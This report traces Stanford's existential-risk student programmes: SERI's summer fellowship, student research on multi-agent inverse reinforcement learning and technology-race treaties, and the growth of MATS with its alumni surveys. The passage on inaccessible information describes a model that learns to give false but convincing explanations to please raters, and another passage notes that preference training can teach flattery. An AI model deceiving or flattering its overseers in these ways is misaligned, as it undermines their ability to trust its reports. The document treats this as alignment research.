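Chua and Abele counted 959 participants in the programme in the first half of 2021, and another 289 in a summer round that they ran with Stanford. Participants in two earlier rounds gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it to a friend. However, response rates were only about 30%, and people who lose interest in a course don't usually fill in its survey. The Centre for Effective Altruism itself noted a gap between finishing an introductory course and taking any significant action.

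### Where some of them went

There is little public information about the careers of the club's former members. Stanford EA's alumni page has details for only two people. One is Felipe Calero Forero, who graduated in computer science in 2023 and did research at GovAI, an AI governance institute, and at RAND. He worked on AI policy and compute governance, the use of control over computer chips to regulate AI. It is unclear from the page how much the club influenced this.

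The other is Jeyapragasan, who set up AI safety programmes at Harvard and MIT after SERI and, under the name kuhanj, announced a new organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. He now works at Civitech on strengthening democracy. His is the best-documented case of a changed career, but it is still hard to say what changed it. He found effective altruism without the club's help, and later became an organiser because of McKinnon's encouragement and a chance place at a retreat. He said he might never have found the work otherwise. His later move also illustrates a problem with the multiplier argument, which depends on recruits staying for 80,000 hours when few people have careers that steady.

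*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 essay by Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a third case. Aric knew the leaders of Stanford's club but never had time to take part. They invited him to help with similar work at MIT. He also went to a workshop on AI risk, which convinced him that the problem was serious, and he eventually joined 80,000 Hours to make videos, where his acting experience was useful. Aric would not appear on any list of the club's members, so such lists can understate a club's influence as well as exaggerate it.

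### What would have happened anyway

These cases can't show what difference the club made. Organisers naturally name the people who did well. Even a complete list wouldn't show this, because students who volunteer for ten weeks of reading about existential risk are already unusual, and some would have found the field through a web search, as Jeyapragasan did.

He considered this objection. By his count, the club had taken about ten people from knowing little about effective altruism to being dedicated to careers guided by it, and had helped at least five others who were already committed. Even as the club's leader, he thought that perhaps half of the most committed members would have ended up that way without it, though this was only an impression.

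The Centre for Effective Altruism, which paid for his post, made a more systematic attempt. For *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020), it surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of its larger grants in 2019, apparently including Stanford's. Staff judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of the ideas. They rated the group's influence as weak in 64 of these cases, moderate in 19 and strong in 3, or about one strong case for every 50 people surveyed. The Centre was judging its own grants, but its standards were not especially generous. Staff rated the influence as weak even for one person who had chosen a job they thought they would not have considered without their group.

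According to the review, Stanford's club had grown from a small committee to 13 organisers, and 195 people took its introductory courses in 2020. The Centre gave Jeyapragasan much of the credit, but also mentioned support from experienced effective altruists, the arrival of several committed graduate students, and the start of SERI at around the same time. When a commenter marvelled at how much the club had grown in a year, Jeyapragasan replied that most of the growth had come in the second year and that he had been lucky in his location, his grant and his fellow organisers.

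Asya reports much more encouraging figures. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 25% listed a university group among their top four influences, more than listed anything else. This is good evidence that many people in the field passed through such groups and valued them. But the survey left out people who attended a group and then went into unrelated careers such as banking, and it doesn't show how many respondents would have entered the field anyway. The choice of respondents may also have favoured recent programmes. Eli Rose, who worked on the team's 2020 survey, explained that it had focused on people who were likely to have been influenced fairly recently.

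### What other universities found

A group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver asked students about their plans at the start and end of a course. Stanford's organisers don't seem to have published a similar survey. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes the UBC group's first year, 2024–25. They had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety, but about 50 people joined their programmes. Their technical course got 58 applications in its first term, and they accepted 32.

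Josh had expected many of these students to change careers. Like Jeyapragasan, he believed in the multiplier effect, and he thought students give their careers so little thought that a strong argument would sway many of them. At the first session, 22 people rated their agreement with a statement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and the average was 3.41. At the last session, 16 people answered and the average was 3.69. The median was 3.5 both times.

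Even that small rise might not reflect anyone changing their mind. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match each person's first and last answers. But if the final 16 respondents were all among the original 22, and the six missing at the end had started with an average of about 2.7, their absence alone would account for the whole increase.

The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group contributed to at least some of those career choices. Josh suggested that there weren't more because paid positions are scarce and competitive, some students face family or financial pressure, and the arguments can take months or years to absorb fully. UBC also had no faculty interested in AI safety and no major organisations nearby. Stanford's club may well have done better, since it had a paid organiser, two sympathetic professors and the Bay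 Area's AI safety groups nearby. The UBC result is still a good reason not to treat attendance as evidence that students changed careers.

Organisers at the Georgia Institute of Technology found much the same gap. Yixiong and Parv (2025), in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, estimate that over 90% of their engaged members had taken the introductory course, but that fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged. The second figure makes the course look weak, but anyone who hears only from successful alumni will get something like the first, which makes it look essential.

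The following year was much better. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026) reported that more than 15 members had won paid fellowships or full-time jobs. However, almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship or seemed likely to stay in the field had expressed an interest in AI safety early on. The organisers concluded that they should spend more time on a few promising people, which is also what Jeyapragasan wished he had done. This may be the best way to help the field, but it makes it harder to tell how much difference the group made, since the most promising students are probably also the most likely to succeed without help. Of about 40 participants in a programme of self-directed technical study, only two still worked with the group.

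AI Safety Camp, which is more intensive than an introductory reading course, puts participants in research teams with a mentor. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation, concluded that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The rate for an introductory reading course is probably lower.

Better evidence would compare participants with similar people who did not take part, but very few such comparisons exist in the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an evaluation specialist examined 17 training and career programmes and found that none had published one. The specialist proposed comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be about equally able and keen, so a large difference in how many work on AI safety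 18 months later would probably be due to the programme. Even then, a new researcher adds little to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that his programme aims mainly to get talented people into AI safety faster. He said that admitting weaker applicants for an experiment would do significant harm when there may be only a few years left before human-level AI. Speed is a benefit if he is right about the timing. But a near-miss study needs no change to admissions, because it can use applications that programmes have already scored, and it could measure both whether people start work and how much sooner they do.

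SERI's summer research programme would suit a study like this much better than Stanford's introductory course, which the organisers kept expanding to let more people in. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, more than 250 Stanford students applied for the summer programme's 20 places in 2020.

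## The summer research fellowship

The fellowship should be the easiest part of SERI's work to trace, because it pays students to study one question full time and present what they find. It was hard to get into at first, with fewer than one in twelve applicants accepted in 2020. The Stanford Daily reported that accepting every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. That is roughly consistent with stipends of $7,500 for 250 applicants, which would total almost $1.9 million.

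### From application to poster

For summer 2026, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) took applications until 20 March, held interviews after spring break and planned to make offers in mid-April. Applicants had to still be Stanford students in the following academic year. First-years, sophomores, juniors, master's students and seniors staying on for a master's degree could apply. SERI also described the fellowship as open to all current students, undergraduate and graduate, but its list of eligible groups leaves out doctoral students.

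The hardest part of applying was probably the proposal. In its guide for applicants, apparently from 2021 or soon after, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative asked for fewer than 500 words covering a research question, a method, an argument that the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. As well as showing that their work was relevant to a risk, applicants had to think about who would use the findings, what decisions those people would make and how the research would reach them. One model answer proposed specifications for screening DNA orders, so that nobody could easily order the parts of a synthetic pandemic agent.

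Many of the organisers' warnings were about projects that were too large. They approved of a plan to build simple models of how a crisis between states escalates, but thought ten weeks was too short to work out which government policies would best reduce pandemic risk, or how humanity should govern all of AI. They marked down a question about which institutions would better represent future generations because several papers had already answered it. They recommended that beginners read the Wikipedia article on a topic, skim its references, and then bring ideas to office hours.

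In 2020 applicants also had to find their own mentor before applying. This must have favoured students who already knew a professor, or were confident enough to write to one. The mentor can now be a faculty member, a postdoctoral researcher or an industry expert, and gives weekly advice on the project and its design.

Fellows work full time on campus, with desks in Encina Hall, which houses CISAC. They attend small weekly seminars with scholars of existential risk. They also attend discussions and social events, which SERI considers an important part of the programme because it wants to build a community of researchers. At the end each fellow presents a poster, but SERI doesn't ask for a paper.

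The 2026 stipend is $8,000 for ten weeks, which is $800 a week, or $20 an hour for a 40-hour week. The first summer's stipend was $7,500, or $750 a week if that summer also lasted ten weeks. The stipend has risen by less than 7% in six years, while US consumer prices have risen by about a quarter.

Stanford's funding website showed 164 active applications for 2026. SERI did not announce how many places it had, so the acceptance rate cannot be calculated. That is well below the 250 applications in 2020, although the pandemic had cancelled many other summer plans that year, which may have inflated demand. Even 164 applications would be a useful pool for comparing narrowly accepted with narrowly rejected applicants, particularly as SERI interviews candidates and presumably ranks them.

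### Opening to the world, then only to Stanford

SERI limited the first summer to Stanford students. For the second, it accepted applicants from anywhere in the world and ran the ten-week program online (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2021). The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on existential risk that has since closed, did not offer its own summer fellowship that year, so its staff helped run SERI's.

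The organisers advertised the fellowship on the EA Forum partly because junior researchers had few other chances to work on existential risk that summer. One mentor agreed, but also encouraged readers to apply elsewhere, since most people need to make many applications to get one place. A student whom SERI turned down in 2021 had fewer alternatives than one would have today, so a place probably made more difference then.

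In 2022 the fellowship moved from Stanford to Berkeley, where the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2022) held it in person between June and August. The organisers mainly wanted undergraduates and graduate students, but anyone could apply. International applicants could only join remotely because the organisers could not help with visas. Fellows could do technical or governance research on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk or climate change, or work on field-building projects.

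By 2025 the fellowship was again open only to Stanford students, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*. SERI doesn't seem to have explained the change. One possible reason is that outsiders interested in AI had better options by then, including MATS.

### What the students worked on

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* features nine projects by title. Sorted by risk, they look like this:

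| Risk | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Inferring the goals of several interacting agents; learning to give advice from user feedback; China's "national team" approach to AI policy | 3 |
| Technology races | Treaties that enforce themselves | 1 |
| Pandemics and engineered organisms | A global outbreak of human-transmissible bird flu; the safety and security of engineered microbial communities | 2 |
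| Nuclear war | Nationalism, media and public opinion in India | 1 |
| Sudden loss of sunlight | Balanced diets from foods that people could still produce | 1 |
| Environmental change | Managing novel ecosystems | 1 |

Three of the nine projects were about AI, or four if the treaty project counts. The project on diets is hard to assign to a single risk, because a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid could each block sunlight.

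Climate change had been the most common subject among applicants in 2020, but only the ecosystems project is close to that subject here. The EA Forum may have attracted people who cared more about AI. SERI's requirement that projects study worst cases would also have ruled out most ordinary climate projects.

The nine projects may not be typical, as organisers may have picked them from a group about three times as large. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021) lists a $210,000 grant for the fellowship's stipends, enough for 28 students at the 2020 rate. Founders Pledge mentions two other projects, both probably from 2020. One was about the "nuclear hotline", and the other was an attempt to forecast the speed of an AI "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI's abilities to far beyond human level.

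### Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

The project on inferring goals led to a publicly available paper, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021), which reviewed research on how a machine could learn what several people want by watching them interact. The author gave a New York University email address, so the wider admissions seem to have brought in someone from outside Stanford. The mentor was Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped found the research group Epoch AI.

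In reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a numerical score, called a reward, and the system learns to behave in ways that earn a high one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone behave and tries to infer what reward that person is pursuing. It can then use that reward to guide its own actions. This is attractive for alignment because people are bad at writing down everything they care about. In the multi-agent version, the system has to infer the rewards of several people whose choices affect one another, such as drivers merging into one lane.

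Early methods assumed that the people being watched acted perfectly, so they treated every mistake as a preference. Bergerson's example is a two-on-two soccer game on a five-by-five grid. Rain might make all the players miss passes for a day. This is noise, or random variation that tends to even out over many games. A player might also overvalue whatever is nearby, and shoot when a pass to a distant teammate would be better. This is a bias, and watching more games won't remove it. An observer who assumed the player was an expert would conclude that the player liked shooting more than winning.

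Sometimes no reward function fits people's choices. Bergerson's example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices. The first is between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people choose the certain $1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Removing the same chance from both options shouldn't change which is better, so no fixed values for the three prizes can explain both answers.

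The main remedy Bergerson found for noise is maximum entropy, which assumes that people usually, but not always, do what is better for them. The probability of a course of action is proportional to e^*R*, where *R* is its total reward. If one route is worth 2 to a driver and the only other route is worth 1, the driver takes the better one with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. An occasional trip on the worse route therefore doesn't imply that the driver prefers it. The method is limited to fairly small problems because it requires adding up the probabilities of everything the people might have done, which takes a lot of computation.

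Bergerson also examined what the system should assume about how people respond to one another. The usual assumption is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. People often fail to reach one, partly because finding it can take an enormous amount of calculation. There may also be several equilibria, with no way to tell which one people will settle on.

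One looser alternative is a correlated equilibrium, in which people coordinate through a shared signal. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing. If both stop, each gets 4 points; if both go, they crash and get nothing; if one goes, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If they choose independently and each goes half the time, which is one of the game's Nash equilibria, they average 2.5 points. If a traffic light picks one at random to go, they average 3, and neither can gain by disobeying it. A system that assumes the drivers choose independently would miss the effect of the light.

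Other methods use an equilibrium that allows for mistakes. Bergerson reports that, in one navigation task, one such method learned rewards that had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.56 for an older method. Another group of researchers tried to infer how many steps ahead each driver was thinking, and tested their method on real drivers merging into traffic. The method assumed that this number stayed constant for each driver, but the data suggested that it changed as drivers competed to go first.

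Bergerson concluded that a Nash equilibrium is a poor model of human behaviour and that the looser alternatives do better, and recommended combining them with methods that let people react to one another over time. But the evidence is mixed. In two simple grid games, the method that assumed a Nash equilibrium recovered the rewards without error, slightly beating the one that assumed a correlated equilibrium. Those games contained no noise, so this may only show that assuming a Nash equilibrium works when people make no mistakes. Bergerson ran no new experiments, and most of the methods in the review were tested by their inventors on different games, so they are hard to rank.

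In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, which Bergerson cites, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe a deeper difficulty. The same behaviour can come from someone with sensible goals who pursues them badly, or someone with odd goals who pursues them well. More observation can't distinguish the two, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably do so either. A system therefore needs assumptions about human error from another source, such as psychology. Bergerson suggests modelling particular biases, which is one way to supply these assumptions, but acknowledges in the review that modelling the biases wrongly would make the inferred goals wrong too.

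The problem still matters even though chatbot developers mostly don't use inverse reinforcement learning. They commonly train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and they make much the same assumption that people usually, but not always, pick the answer they think is better. If people consistently prefer flattering answers to correct ones, the model will learn to flatter.

### Why a treaty might enforce itself

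SERI published only the title of the student project *Self-Enforcing Treaties Reduce Risk from Technology Races*, but researchers it supported have described the problem. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. They thank SERI for financial and logistical help and presented the work at a conference in 2021, so their work may be connected to the student project, but they don't mention the fellowship.

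In their model, each state has a research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The better performer is more likely to win, and a number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is, from low values, where luck matters a great deal, to very high ones, where the leader almost always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

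A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely. The number *η* measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing. If *P* is the first state's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

*s*₁*P* + (1 − *η*)*s*₂(1 − *P*).

Now suppose that the states are equally capable and know it. Each wins half the time if they choose the same safety level. A little extra safety makes a state's own victory safer, which is worth 1/2 per unit. It also hands the rival *m*/4 of the chance of winning per unit, and each such loss costs *ηs*. The state stops adding safety when the two balance:

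1/2 = *ηsm*/4, so *s* = 2/(*mη*), up to a maximum of 1.

The formula shows why decisive races are dangerous: doubling *m* can halve the level of safety. It also shows that enmity does the same damage. With *m* = 8 and *η* = 0.5, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5, and there is an even chance of disaster. Both would be much better off with a treaty that required full safety, but each would be tempted to cheat:

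| What the states do | First state's payoff | Second state's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep a treaty requiring full safety | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0% |
| The first secretly cuts safety to 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 7% |
| Both race, with safety at 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 50% |

A treaty enforces itself if both sides keep to it out of self-interest, without needing a court or a world government. This treaty doesn't enforce itself in a single race, because the first state gains about 0.03 by cheating. The second state would then have a reason to cut its safety a little further, and so on until both were at 0.5.

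The treaty would hold, however, if the states expected to run many such races and went back to racing for good after anyone cheated. A state that cheated would gain 0.03 once but lose about 0.38 in every later round. That would be enough to deter cheating even if the states cared only a tenth as much about the next race as about the present one.

This is encouraging, but it requires the states to detect cheating and expect another race, and neither is a safe assumption for AI. It is hard to see from outside how much safety work a rival has done, and the winner of one race might gain such a lead that there is no further race.

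*The IAEA Solution*, a paper published by GovAI, examines a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. When coming first brings a very large advantage, such a pact can prevent a race only for certain sizes of gap between the rivals.

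Sharing information about capabilities, an apparent first step towards a treaty, can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the one behind has little chance of winning and the one in front has less need to hurry. But they cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. On balance, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race was very decisive.

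Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. The United States raced partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Better information might well have slowed that race.

### Projects since 2022

Much less is public about later fellows. The site menu on the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* links to featured fellowship projects from 2020 and 2021, but to none from later summers.

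*Rhea Jain*, a profile by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), describes a 2024 fellow, a human biology major whose project was about climate change as an existential risk, from its history to the present. She is most interested in biological risks, global health and emerging technologies. She now works as a research assistant for SERI, writes about climate for its review and helps run the summer fellowship. The profile doesn't show whether she was already planning to work on existential risks when she applied.

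## How a Stanford trial became the MATS research programme

In autumn 2021, a year after the first summer fellowship, SERI organisers Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop tried a narrower programme, meant to find people who already knew the basics of AI alignment and apprentice them to a working researcher. They called it the ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars program, or MATS. It has since grown far larger than the fellowship and operates from Berkeley and London.

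### Six weeks with one mentor

The organisers thought people who finished an introductory alignment course had no obvious next step. SERI announced the trial that December and described its aim as helping these people get from a reading group to a part-time or full-time job. "Alignment theory" meant reasoning about the problem from first principles rather than running experiments.

Zhang and Warlop recruited through AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that an effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, had started. They asked its discussion leaders to name their most promising participants, interviewed those people, and paid the ones they chose to work ten hours a week for six weeks. The only mentor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who later led a team at Anthropic. Scholars worked through his reading list. Then each picked a piece of earlier research, usually a forum post, from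 a set he had chosen and wrote a new post explaining and extending it. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of original research.

SERI called this a "work trial" on the page that collects the posts, and expected 10 to 15 of them. Ryan Kidd, one of the scholars and now the head of MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he remembers only five people in the pilot. Both numbers could be right, because Kidd was describing people who did the two-month projects. If so, Hubinger accepted between a third and a half of those who wrote a post.

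### What the test piece asked for

One of the posts, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, explains Paul Christiano's idea of inaccessible information, which is roughly any information an AI model has that people can't reliably find out.

Suppose developers train a model to explain its predictions, and reward the explanations that people find convincing. The model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. Its real reason is that Bob refuses every third day and today is one of those days. It could instead give the explanation that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold, which is false but sounds more sensible. A person who can't check will reward the false explanation, and the model may learn to give whatever explanation people find most convincing. This may also be easier to learn than giving honest explanations, which requires translating what the model has learned into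 human terms.

Some knowledge may not translate at all. In another of the post's examples, Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots. If people have no concept of them, the model may just answer that she is sick.

The scholar then had to add something new, and argued that powerful AI systems will probably be hard to understand by default. Hidden knowledge helps a system forecast and compete, while training it to be transparent takes extra time, so developers under pressure will tend to deploy the less transparent system. The scholar also reviewed several proposals for building safe AI and argued that most of them depend on solving this problem. The most specific criticism was of a new project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, which planned to collect human-written explanations of a narrator's choices in a text adventure game and train a model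 to produce similar ones. The scholar objected that the model might just learn to write convincing fiction for readers who were, in effect, role-playing as AI inspectors.

This was a sensible test for the job. Hubinger had chosen the original posts, so he could easily spot misreadings. The extension had no right answer, but it tested whether a scholar could find a weak point in somebody else's plan, which is a large part of what alignment theorists do. Publishing the posts also let other researchers challenge them. One reader complained that examples of inaccessible information always feel like cheating, because anyone who can name the missing thing has already partly found it. The scholar defended the idea at some length, but admitted to being "very new to this field".

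The trial took each scholar about 60 hours, at ten hours a week. It couldn't show whether someone could run an experiment or would ever have an original idea. Because Hubinger was the only judge, it also rewarded whatever he found convincing, which is a mild version of the problem in the post.

### From five scholars to sixty

Kidd came to the pilot after a physics PhD at the University of Queensland, where he had run an effective altruism group. While a scholar, he visited Berkeley, met the organisers and gave them a list of suggestions. They then asked him to help run the next round.

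In April 2022, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) invited applications from anyone and offered a choice of six mentors. Scholars would read part-time for four weeks, spend two weeks trying out a project with their mentor, and then spend eight weeks in Berkeley. They would get $16,000 for the Berkeley stage, or $2,000 a week, compared with the $750 SERI had paid its first summer fellows.

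In the same announcement, the organisers said they considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, so they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant" (SERI, 2022). Each mentor set their own questions for applicants. The organisers also believed that many able people stayed out of alignment for mundane reasons, such as lacking contacts, savings or colleagues to talk to.

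Kidd picked the mentors for that summer, mostly people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the Berkeley office where he was working. About 30 scholars took part, and soon MATS had money for 60. He told Haimes that picking mentors himself began to seem a very arbitrary way to steer a young field, so he set up a committee of experts, starting with the people Open Philanthropy consulted about its own grants. For a recent summer programme, 30 advisers reviewed 275 people who wanted to be mentors.

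*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) announced the third round in October 2022. Christian Smith had joined Kidd as co-director. The round had 17 mentors and a possible two-month extension in London. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022), the foundation paid Conjecture, an AI company, to provide the London office and run operations there.

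By the fourth round, 461 people were applying. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 69 got into the initial training and 60 went on to the research stage, 50 of them in person. One mentor took nobody because no applicant was good enough. Of the 33 scholars who asked to continue after the summer, 25 got a place in the extension in London and Berkeley.

| Round | Scholars | Mentors |
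|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (pilot) | 5 | 1 |
| Summer 2022 | about 30 | 6 when applications opened |
| Winter 2022–23 | about 60 | 17 when applications opened |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 |

### How the programme left SERI

Both of the original organisers left during this expansion. According to Kidd, Warlop stayed to help with one more programme, while Zhang left to start an organisation with Dan Hendrycks and is still its chief operating officer. The transcript of the Haimes interview garbles the organisation's name, but it is almost certainly the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that Hendrycks runs. It is separate from the Stanford centre with a similar name.

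SERI gave the programme its name, the two people who started it, and their contacts, but little material support. MIRI described the pilot in its newsletter as run by SERI and mentored by Hubinger. But a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), handled the finances. Open Philanthropy made its first grants for the programme to BERI in November 2021, and also funded the second cohort through BERI. By the third round, the organisers were calling MATS a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, and had support from Conjecture and from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. On stipends, SERI (2022) told applicants that "SERI itself cannot provide any funding" and that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, would pay. The scholars worked in Berkeley, and no announcement from these years lists a mentor from SERI's faculty.

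The programme kept the name SERI MATS until 2023. That spring's call for applicants still described MATS as a joint initiative with SERI, and the organisers were advertising jobs at "SERI MATS" as late as June. Open Philanthropy named SERI as a partner in its grant for the fourth cohort. By late October the programme was inviting applications as "MATS (previously SERI MATS)" (MATS, 2023). The organisers don't seem to have given a reason for the change. The most likely one is that the name had stopped being accurate, since the founders had left and other organisations provided the offices, money and mentors.

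The rest of the name has changed too, dropping "Theory", and MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. The pilot focused on theory, but in summer 2023 about a third of the final projects tested or demonstrated what AI models do, and another fifth tried to work out the mechanisms inside them.

### What MATS reports about its alumni

For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). It then ran its first autumn programme, scheduled to end on 4 December, as part of a move to three rounds a year. The autumn round had a new track in biosecurity (MATS, 2026), one of SERI's original subjects.

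When it advertised the summer programme, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years, with more than 100 mentors. It reported that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up, but it didn't explain how it got these percentages. In 2024 the staff said they were looking up where each former scholar worked, mostly from public information. The 80% figure is fairly good evidence of where people ended up if it comes from a search like that, but much weaker evidence if it comes from a survey.

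The most detailed survey is the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), which covers alumni of the first four MATS programmes. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers.

That is about 56 people. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 or so who didn't reply was working in alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. It is unlikely to be at either extreme, but it is probably below 78% if, as usual, the least involved were the least likely to reply. "Independently" also covers a range of situations. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that working in the field would do much good.

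A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, which would be about 28% of the 446 fellows if MATS sent it to all of them. MATS describes the sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

The published results are also hard to interpret. Adding up the figures for each cohort gives about 95% of respondents at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI). Most respondents must therefore be counted in both groups, so the figures can't show how many left for ordinary jobs at AI companies. The accompanying summary gives a lower range for AI safety organisations, 50 to 80% or more.

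### Whether MATS changed their plans

The organisers had looked for applicants with "strong motivation to pursue a career in AI alignment research" who already knew the field, so most of them could be expected to go on to work in it. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the best people, not those for whom it can make the largest difference, because it wants to turn them into research leaders quickly. He also said it is still hard to tell what would have happened otherwise.

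MATS has asked its scholars what they would have done without the programme. In summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues found that 50% might have done research independently, 46% might have studied on their own and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Scholars could choose more than one answer. One would have worked with the same mentor anyway, but remotely and in "a much worse environment". Another would have helped with research to make AI more capable. Only 17 people answered an optional question comparing MATS with the summer they would otherwise have had. All 17 thought they would have spent the time less usefully, eight of them much less.

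Alumni gave a more mixed picture in the 2024 survey. Some 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, but the survey combined the two answers, and "possibly" is a very weak claim. Only 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months. And 30% would have come without any stipend, so money had not been holding them back. A few thought the programme had done them some harm, including one who left feeling out of place in the AI safety community and less interested in the work.

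In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with getting them a reference from their mentor. Better skills benefit the field. A better résumé or reference may mostly affect which of several good candidates gets a job, although it could also help an employer avoid a bad hire.

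None of these surveys has a comparison group, but MATS now has the records to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. In 2026 it scored applicants centrally for the first time, and mentors ranked those who reached the last stage and put some on waiting lists.

### How much credit belongs to Stanford

The best argument for giving Stanford a lot of credit is that the pilot brought in Kidd. He was a new PhD who had noticed how hard it was to get into the field, and SERI's organisers gave him a place, listened to his suggestions and then let him help run the programme. They could also move fast because Open Philanthropy, which had backed related work in May 2021, paid for the programme that November even though it had no track record. MATS has kept two features of the pilot, close work with a mentor and demanding admission tests.

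Some of the clearest results also date from the SERI years. About 157 of the 446 fellows, just over a third, took part in the four rounds advertised partly under SERI's name. One of them said in the 2024 survey that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has said almost the same thing publicly. A founder can be wrong about what would have happened without MATS, but this is stronger evidence than a general rating of the programme.

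Stanford contributed very little to MATS's success. The first scholars came through a course in Cambridge, their mentor was not from SERI, and a Berkeley charity held the money. The pilot was also very small, and Kidd and Smith were in charge for most of the programme's growth. MATS now lists them as its co-founders, although Kidd has also called Zhang a co-founder. Smith studied at Stanford, but there is no sign that SERI recruited him there.

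Someone else might well have started a similar programme soon afterwards. Kidd told Haimes that almost everyone in the field could get a project funded in the summer of 2022, and that MATS was one of the few to survive. He attributes its survival to careful management and to a way of choosing mentors that funders trusted, both of which he developed after the pilot. In a 2024 talk, *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, he said that he joined the leadership team "and the old leadership team left".

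SERI probably deserves credit for starting MATS perhaps a year or two earlier than it would otherwise have started, and for a share of what the programme's first few cohorts achieved. It deserves much less credit for the programme's present size or what recent fellows have done. Stanford's own students probably benefited even less, since the pilot took people recommended by a course in England and later rounds were open to applicants worldwide.

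## Stanford AI Alignment, the student group founded in 2022

In spring 2022 the organisers of Stanford EA decided to split off a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA). It could help Stanford undergraduates who had only just heard that AI might be dangerous, for whom MATS could do little.

Stanford AI Alignment's founder, Gabriel Mukobi, was a computer science student. According to the Washington Post story in the Anchorage Daily News, during a gap year in the pandemic he first heard that AI could wipe out humanity, and found it hard to believe. At the time he was more concerned about animal welfare and wanted to promote alternatives to meat. He then joined Stanford EA, and by 2022 AI was advancing so fast that the warnings seemed prescient. Mukobi's forum profile from this period lists him as co-president of both groups.

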